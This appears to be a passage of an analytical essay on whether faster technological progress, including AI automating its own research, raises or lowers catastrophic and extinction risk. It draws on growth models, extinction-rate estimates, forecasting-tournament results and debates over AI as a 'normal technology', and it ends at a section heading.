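Many new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and 20 ideas make 190. In general, n ideas make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. *Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, builds a model of economic growth on this process and compares it to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. Each successful new variety can then be used in further crosses.

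Most combinations are useless, though, and someone has to find the useful ones. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs. A laboratory testing 1,000 pairs a year would need about 500 years to test them all, and another thousand ideas would not make it work faster. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones.

Even if people could test every combination, the result might only be steady growth. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats new ideas as recipes drawn from a list of ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, 10 ingredients make about a thousand recipes and 20 make about a million. But if excellent recipes are exponentially rare, the best of a million is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand.

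Historical data also show that progress takes more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips about every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law, had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density still grew exponentially, because research effort rose enough to make up for the falling productivity.

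The claim that capability grows faster than linearly is correct for computer chips, but past discoveries did not drive that growth by themselves. Companies also had to keep adding researchers, and the supply of people is limited.

### Could AI supply the researchers?

AI systems that could do research would remove that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that such systems could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

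MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the amount of research effort in the world. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI research effort depends on how capable the models are and how many copies companies can run. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year (10 × 2.5).

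As long as AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, this growth has little effect on the total. But suppose AI's contribution grows to equal that of all human researchers. If the trend continued for one more year, AI would contribute 25 times as much as people, and total research effort would be about 13 times what it was a year earlier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before limits such as the electricity supply stop the growth, probably within a decade. They estimate that until then, AI research effort would grow more than tenfold a year on average, even if AI did not improve its own software.

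AI that improved its own software could speed up progress further, but only if the gains did not shrink too fast. If the first AI researchers built successors that performed twice as well, and those successors managed only a 50 per cent improvement, progress would soon slow down. Most technologies behave like this. The first successful plain-paper photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959, saved its engineers some time as they designed the next one, but the effect faded almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating.

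The step from research effort to progress is the weakest in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. Thirteen times the effort would produce much less than 13 times the progress if ideas kept getting harder to find, or if laboratories and factories could not keep up. They accept that progress would speed up less in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The same limit would apply to many weapons, since somebody has to build and test them.

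### Measurements of AI progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on how much research AI already does, including success rates for agents working on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

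*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cautions that the rates are not strictly comparable because staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people, although one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

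Anthropic uses a different measure, saying that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Both companies' figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the models are improving as a result.

Estimates of that speed differ. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. iXBT reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's figure is only about a sixth higher.

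METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a much bigger change when it investigated progress at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the evidence most relevant to whether the acceleration will last.

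Progress can speed up simply because companies spend more on staff and hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it could keep speeding up without any increase in either. Better models make AI research more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. They calculate that the gain in productivity would outweigh this difficulty if every extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is only 9 per cent, though it has been rising.

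In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Speed alone would not settle the question either, because the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying process, and that such a process can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

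In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, but it means that feedback outweighs diminishing returns under those assumptions. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks it measured, so software research is not yet fully automated.

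By contrast, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that using more AI agents will produce more repetition and wasted effort, and that progress will look closer to linear in retrospect.

AI is probably speeding up AI research, but nobody knows how far this will go. The evidence that AI is speeding up technology as a whole is much weaker. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers, whereas a new reactor or vaccine needs years of building or testing.

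### Does destructive power grow too?

*Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), by John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a general reason to think that advances in technology raise the risk. Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. People could not think or react any faster, so they used the extra speed to operate over larger areas. For a long time this expansion absorbed many of the tensions that new technology caused, but he thought that by the middle of the twentieth century the effects of technology had reached the size of the Earth, leaving no room for more expansion.

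Von Neumann also thought that nobody could separate useful techniques from dangerous ones. His main example was climate control. A country that learned to prevent hurricanes or melt ice fields would also learn how to ruin another country's weather. Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Von Neumann wrote that "for progress there is no cure." A ban on dangerous technologies would have to cover the whole world, and any authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already resolved their conflicts.

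Several of his forecasts were wrong. He expected people to control the climate within a few decades and thought energy might become free. He also expected the crisis to become far worse by 1980, and although the superpowers built many more weapons, they did not fight a nuclear war. But he was early to suggest that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the planet. He himself warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong.

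Nuclear weapons have not kept growing in power and number as technology has advanced. The largest bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, and the world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as in the mid-1980s, although computers have improved enormously. Governments chose to make those cuts and could reverse them, because the knowledge of how to build the weapons remains. The amount people could destroy may therefore keep growing even when their arsenals do not.

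### Natural and human-made extinction risks

Human extinction is the one kind of catastrophe for which researchers have a long baseline. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time humans have survived to estimate how high the natural risk could be. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

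At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 10 per cent. The true rate is probably also below this limit, but that is much less certain. Applying the same 10 per cent standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives the lowest limit, 1 in 870,000 a year. Other species in the genus died out during that time, so this limit applies only if "humanity" means the whole lineage.

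Other evidence fits these limits. Species related to humans typically lasted several hundred thousand years or more, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years.

No such limit exists for human-made risks, because people have lived with them for too short a time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead illustrate these risks with John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, which is more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit and more than 250 times the 1 in 870,000 limit.

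However, Kennedy was guessing, and the figure of one in a thousand is an assumption. The calculation also uses the most dangerous year. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, the risk from that crisis averages about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is higher than the lowest natural limit but well below the other two.

Even so, human-made extinction risks plausibly exceed natural ones. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible, but it also notes that to kill everyone, a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth.

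The comparison between human-made and natural extinction risks does not show that the risk rises every year. Human-made risks would also exceed natural ones if the risk had jumped once in 1945 and then stayed constant or fallen. The comparison also leaves out disasters with survivors. Natural plagues have killed tens of millions of people, so the natural rate of catastrophes on that scale is far higher than the natural rate of human extinction.

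### Do safeguards fall behind?

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about faster technological progress because people and institutions would not speed up along with it. If they did, history would simply happen faster. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In that decade, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

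Ordinary procedures can also cause delays. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Von Neumann similarly worried that a minor invention in weaponry might decide a war before the other side had time to develop a countermeasure.

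Some safeguards are slow, but others are themselves technologies. AI could speed up vaccine design and the search for software flaws, though it could help less with treaties or court cases. Governments can also prepare in advance, for example by stockpiling medicines. Some economists argue that faster growth lowers total risk. The claim that safeguards always grow more slowly than dangers is therefore too strong, and whether they do may depend on the danger.

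### The objection from past false alarms

People have often predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong. ITIF points out that people feared digital technology would bring unchecked automation, lost privacy, screen addiction and dependence on machines, and argues that its benefits have vastly outweighed the harm. It also points out that the main ideas behind AI are many decades old, and concludes that AI is one more step in a steady evolution.

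The poor record of past warnings is a good reason to be sceptical of the next one, especially if it resembles them. But most of the fears on ITIF's list concern jobs, privacy and habits, and exaggerated fears about screens are weak evidence about whether an engineered virus could kill millions. Steady evolution can also compound. Chip density, for example, rose step by step over decades to millions of times its original level.

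Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In an answer to Canadian members of parliament, transcribed on openparliament.ca, he agreed that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong about their effects, "but some of them were right sometimes", and gave nuclear weapons as his example. He added that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because it could automate the process of automation.

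Nuclear weapons turned out to be a real danger, but they are not a general-purpose technology and have not caused the global catastrophe that many people feared. CFCs are closer to the example Bourgon needs. The chemists who warned about them in 1974 were right, and governments acted before the worst happened. A warning that people heed can look mistaken afterwards, which is another problem with counting false alarms.

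His claim about automating automation is a version of the compounding argument, so it depends on how much AI speeds up research, which cannot be measured by counting past alarms.

### What survival so far can show

No technology has caused human extinction, but nobody would be left to record it if one had. This selection effect could make past risk look lower than it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much survivorship bias might distort their estimate of natural risk and found that the distortion is usually small. If the yearly risk had been very high, the few lineages that survived long enough to study their own fossils would mostly have reached that point early, with only a short history behind them, but humans have a long one. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the upper limits on the yearly risk. The distortion becomes severe only if intelligent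 observers almost never appear early, which the researchers consider implausible. Some human communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

That reassurance depends on a very long record, and powerful technology has a short one. Humanity's survival over the 81 years since 1945 rules out only a constant extinction risk above about 2.8 per cent a year, by the same 10 per cent standard that gave the limit of 1 in 87,000. A risk of 1 per cent a year would be intolerable, yet at that rate humanity would have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving those years.

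It is even harder to tell from the record whether the hazard rate is rising. Suppose someone initially thinks the doubling hazard and the constant hazard in the table are equally likely. After 40 years without a catastrophe, the probability of the doubling hazard falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. After 80 years it is still 41 per cent, although under that hazard the yearly risk would have reached 1.6 per cent.

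Near misses might give an earlier warning, because people survive to report them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply an average of more than one nuclear close call per decade. But governments keep many military incidents secret, so a fall in reported close calls could mean either that the weapons had become safer or that fewer incidents had become public.

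## Whether growth also buys safety

Even if the hazard rate is rising, slowing down may not make anyone safer, because a slower society spends longer in whatever danger it already faces. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this idea and concludes that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely. The December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) restates the claim, saying that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Both versions concern only existential catastrophe, so a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not count.

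### Less time at each dangerous level

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on a society's level of technology. This is state risk, which lasts as long as society stays at that level. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since a nuclear war could start in any year the weapons exist, even if no one invents anything new.

Suppose a society takes 100 years to pass through a dangerous range of technology, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, and is safe afterwards. The cumulative risk is 0.2, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. If the society moves twice as fast, it spends 50 years in danger, so the cumulative risk halves and the chance of survival rises to about 90 per cent.

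Moving faster can help even if each new level is more dangerous than the last. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year in the first half of the range and 0.3 per cent in the second. The slow society still has an 82 per cent chance of surviving the whole range, compared with 90 per cent for the fast one. But the slow society has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first 50 years, compared with 90 per cent for the fast one, because it has not yet reached the more dangerous levels. A comparison limited to those 50 years would therefore make moving faster look like a mistake.

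The example depends on the next levels of technology being safe. If they had a hazard rate of 0.4 per cent a year, the fast society would spend the second half of the century at that rate, and its chance of surviving the century would be 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the slow society.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if the hazard rate never falls far enough, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of growth, so faster growth cannot make it more likely. If the rate does eventually fall towards zero, faster growth brings that safety sooner. In their model, stopping is the worst choice because a society that stayed at today's level of technology would face today's risk for ever. Even returning to the technology of 1924, when the hazard rate was probably lower, would mostly make people live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

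This answer considers whether a catastrophe ever happens, but not when. A society that stayed at a level with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that moved quickly to a permanent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would last about 1,000. Both would eventually end, but far more people could live in the slower one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

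### Why a richer society might choose more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, in effect a government for the whole world, who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The hazard rate becomes

k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, A is the level of technology, measured by how much the society could consume, and x is the share of that amount that it does consume. The rest pays for safety. It might go on pandemic monitoring, or it might be income that people forgo because of a ban on a profitable but dangerous process. The exponents α and β determine how strongly the hazard rate responds to technology and to consumption.

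The model assumes that β is greater than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. But if the society keeps its old level of consumption and spends the whole gain on safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter of its old value, and the hazard rate halves. The society could also consume about 41 per cent more than before without increasing the risk. If β were smaller than α, the hazard rate would rise even if the society spent the whole gain on safety.

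Whether the planner chooses safety depends on how much people value extra consumption. As a society gets richer, it gains less from each further increase in consumption and has more to lose if everyone dies. In the model, the planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, and the risk rises with technology. Later the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows such a path as countries develop. Others have since applied the idea to pollution.

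The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-term survival only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. If each doubling adds the same amount, the rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is still certain in the end. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, each doubling adds about 71 per cent as much as the previous one, which they consider a typical economic estimate.

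That simulation starts in 1949 and sets the present hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year. The planner starts spending on safety around 2049. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent. Even on the model's own assumptions, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see.

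The model also implies that two centuries after the planner starts spending on safety, society gives up roughly nine tenths of what it could consume, though it is still several times richer than when the spending began. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and any spending that also prevents smaller disasters.

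### Do rich societies behave like this?

Some evidence suggests that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. He describes most of this evidence as correlational. It also concerns harms such as illness and pollution, where the people who pay for protection usually get much of the benefit. But protection against extinction benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay.

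A country's wealth may not be enough to protect it, even from a danger within its own borders. The United States was already one of the richest countries in the world when doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but its refiners did not sell unleaded petrol widely until the 1970s.

In the simulation, the planner discounts future wellbeing by 2 per cent a year and still ends up paying for safety, so the planner does not need to be especially far-sighted. But the planner does have to understand the risk and act on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling, and that nobody may take the necessary measures if the values of very powerful AI systems become fixed before anyone realises that consumption raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure would reverse their result.

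### The time of perils

The rise and fall of risk in the model matches an idea popular among writers on existential risk, that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end in either lasting safety or destruction.

The value of preventing a catastrophe now depends greatly on whether they are right. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for ever, humanity will survive about four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and zero afterwards, removing this century's risk raises the chance of a very long future from 80 to 100 per cent.

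The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly assumed a time of perils without arguing strongly for it. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument available. But he was responding to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which consumption drives the risk. Thorstad finds it more plausible that technological growth drives the most worrying risks, in which case the model gives little reason to expect them to fall.

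Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this criticism, since its hazard rate rises with technology itself. That is correct, but the disagreement then shifts to whether β is greater than α. They assume it is, because otherwise a society in the model could survive only by cutting its consumption to nothing, but they have no measurement of either number. For some technologies there may be no affordable protection, as in Bostrom's story of a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. The model therefore gives a mechanism that could end a time of perils, which earlier writers had mostly failed to provide, but it is weak evidence that the danger will end.

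### When the act of inventing is the danger

Transition risk comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of an advanced virology laboratory and of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. A society that stopped developing new technologies would avoid this risk.

How speed affects transition risk depends on how much it changes the yearly hazard. The society that needs 100 years to pass through a dangerous range at 0.2 per cent a year has an 82 per cent chance of survival. If doubling its speed doubles the yearly hazard, it faces 0.4 per cent a year for 50 years, and its chance of survival is unchanged. The economist Charles Jones compares this case to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times the player pulls the trigger, not how quickly. But if doubling the speed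 quadruples the yearly hazard, perhaps because hurried researchers skip safety checks, the society faces 0.8 per cent a year for 50 years, and its chance of survival falls to 67 per cent.

Most societies would face state and transition risk together. Suppose that at today's speed the state risk is 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years, and the transition risk adds 0.05 per cent a year. Suppose also that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly transition risk.

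| Speed | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.40 | 0.025 | 65% |
| Today's | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Double | 0.10 | 0.10 | 82% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 78% |
| Eight times | 0.025 | 0.40 | 65% |

Double speed is the safest here. Moving faster would add more transition risk than it removes in state risk, and moving slower would add more state risk than it removes in transition risk. The 2025 version makes the more general point that the safest growth rate may have an upper limit but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The business newsletter 2PM reproduces the passage in *Strategy* (2026).

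The safest speed may be above zero but still lower than today's. If the transition risk in the example were 0.8 per cent a year at today's speed, the safest choice would be to halve that speed. 2PM's conclusion that speed is "the only instrument that compresses exposure" goes well beyond the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth makes the society in their model safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

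In the 2024 version, good policy also makes transition risk less sensitive to speed. Once the planner is spending on safety, and with the simulation's parameter values (including β = 2), a brief acceleration increases total risk only if the yearly hazard grows faster than the fifth power of speed. This result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases is one example because a single system can cover many laboratories, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limit and say that the model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

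### Does a general-purpose technology speed up protection as much as danger?

The argument for speed also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of what can happen otherwise. The hazard rate in it is A × x, where x now stands for safety measures that improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to the rest of technology:

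x = 1/(1 + t)²

where t is time. If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate falls quickly and the cumulative risk never exceeds 2. That is a high risk, but it leaves a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology instead grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit. The chance of surviving for ever is then zero, and the acceleration has caused the catastrophe.

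Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 years and the defence against it in 44, with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over those 20 years is about 90 per cent. If progress on both is twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 10 years and the chance rises to 95 per cent. If only progress on the dangerous capability is twice as fast, the gap grows to 32 years and the chance falls to 85 per cent.

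A general-purpose technology is more likely than a weapon to speed up both harmful and protective work. Electricity powered hospitals as well as arms factories, and an AI model that helps someone design a virus might also help someone else design a vaccine. But people usually have to test, manufacture and distribute an invention before it protects anyone, and some dangers also require laws or treaties. Clancy estimates that basic research takes about 20 years to affect productivity and health in the leading economies, and another 54 years to benefit the average person in the world. An engineered pandemic could spread worldwide within weeks or months. The 54-year estimate is an average for income and health in general, and governments can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with Covid vaccines. Still, general-purpose AI could speed up harmful and protective research equally without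 speeding up testing, manufacturing, distribution and lawmaking as much.

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Von Neumann expected any separation of useful from harmful science to last no more than about a decade. Clancy replies that if AI is about to transform society, even a few years could be valuable.

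### Clancy's estimate for faster science

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the choice. He compared a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. The pause leaves people with somewhat less income and worse health later on, but it also delays by a year the start of a period when many more people can engineer deadly viruses. He left out the dangers of AI, so his answer applies to biology and not to every general-purpose technology.

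He explains the calculation with a parent deciding on behalf of a child, who will be born just as the dangerous period begins, and a future grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each dangerous year. One more such year puts both lives at risk, so it costs 2d lifetimes. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through improved health. The costs and benefits are equal when

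2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which gives a d of about 0.19 per cent.

Clancy's full model gives a break-even point of about 0.15 per cent, or 0.13 per cent with more realistic assumptions about health. At 0.15 per cent, engineered pandemics would kill about 12 million people in an average year, more than Covid did in 2021. If the expected toll is lower and extinction is impossible, faster science is worth the danger.

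### What the forecasters expected

Clancy estimated the likely toll using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, exchanged arguments, revised their forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy. The table shows their median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

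| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so their median could easily have been different with another group.

To turn these forecasts into yearly deaths, Clancy had to assume how many people each pandemic would kill. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra mortality of 0.0021 per cent a year in the dangerous period, and the experts' imply 0.0385 per cent. With today's population, those rates mean an average of about 170,000 and 3.1 million deaths a year respectively. Even the experts' figure is only about a quarter of the break-even level. On deaths alone, faster science is worthwhile under both groups' forecasts, although the experts' numbers make it about 30 per cent less valuable than it would be without the danger.

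The forecasts also rise and then fall, as they would in a time of perils. After Clancy adjusted them for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe transforms the world first, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of a large engineered pandemic rose from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent in the next two decades, then fell to 0.13 per cent. The superforecasters' estimates barely changed, at 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 per cent. Clancy considers this weak evidence because the changes are mostly smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts. If the pattern is real, faster science might also end the dangerous period sooner, and would then be worth having even if the risk were much higher.

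### Why the answer turns on extinction

Deaths in a pandemic can be weighed against longer and richer lives, because both affect a limited number of people. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a tiny chance of it can outweigh a year's gains in income and health.

Clancy's results with the more realistic health assumptions imply that a year of science is worth between 2 and 3 per cent of one year of the whole world's present wellbeing. The experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction in each dangerous year. The expected loss equals the benefit if the long-run future is worth about

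0.0215 × 4,375 ≈ 94

years of present wellbeing, where 0.0215 is the benefit of a year of science under the experts' forecasts. (Clancy's own figure is 95.) Anyone who values the future more highly than that should prefer the pause. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of only 1 in 625,000, about 140 times lower, and the threshold rises to about 19,000 years. The simpler health assumptions raise the two thresholds to about 470 and 91,000 years.

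Many people would expect humanity to have more than 95 good years ahead. A value of 19,000 years is harder to accept, unless one gives weight to a small chance that humanity will last millions of years. The value also depends heavily on the discount rate. With modest income growth, the future is worth 95 years at a rate of 1.4 per cent a year, but reaches 19,000 only if the rate is about 0.05 per cent.

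Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the experts, for three reasons. Tournament participants who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. He also suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. Participants who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 per cent, while those who worried least put it at 0.01 per cent. Finally, experts' forecasts in an older study implied between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, but apparently only one took place.

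Clancy puts the chance that the experts are right at one in four. If they are, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would come too late, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would reduce the risk. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 6 per cent that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, and the same chance that the experts are right, the discoveries are still to come, and faster science would make extinction less likely. Clancy recognises that a 6 per cent chance could still decide the matter if the possible loss were large enough, but he does not trust the model enough to do that calculation. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its risks as two separate aims.

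### How the forecasters have done since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. This weakens Clancy's argument from track records, but it gives no reason to prefer the experts either.

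Both groups underestimated progress in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated the scores by more. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

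Forecasters in the separate survey about the laboratory trial made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much AI would help novices. Neither result is strong evidence about extinction by 2100, because extinction is a much rarer event and the forecast covers a much longer period. But if the superforecasters' low estimates for engineered pandemics depended on slow AI progress, those estimates are probably too low.

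## Whether defence and correction can keep pace

Faster progress makes people safer only if it speeds up protection as well as danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who used the phishing example, think protection against AI's dangers can keep up. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that AI may eventually change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades rather than months or years.

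### Why AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. A company can improve a model in months, but its customers take much longer to reorganise their work. Electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and change how they hired and trained workers.

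Safety concerns slow adoption further when the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

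Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

This slowness helps prevent large accidents. An organisation normally tries a new system on unimportant tasks and drops it if it fails, so the worst mistakes should come while little depends on it. A hospital that adopts a bad tool harms mainly its own patients, which gives local regulators a reason to act. This process resembles the way consumer products are corrected. It offers less protection against a sudden fault in a system that people already trust, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024.

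### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs and growth, but it does not limit misuse, because criminals do not have to satisfy regulators or retrain staff before using an AI model. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover (resilience).

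Someone can therefore accept their claims about the economy but reject their claims about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson does this, as does *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035.

### The example of bug-finding tools

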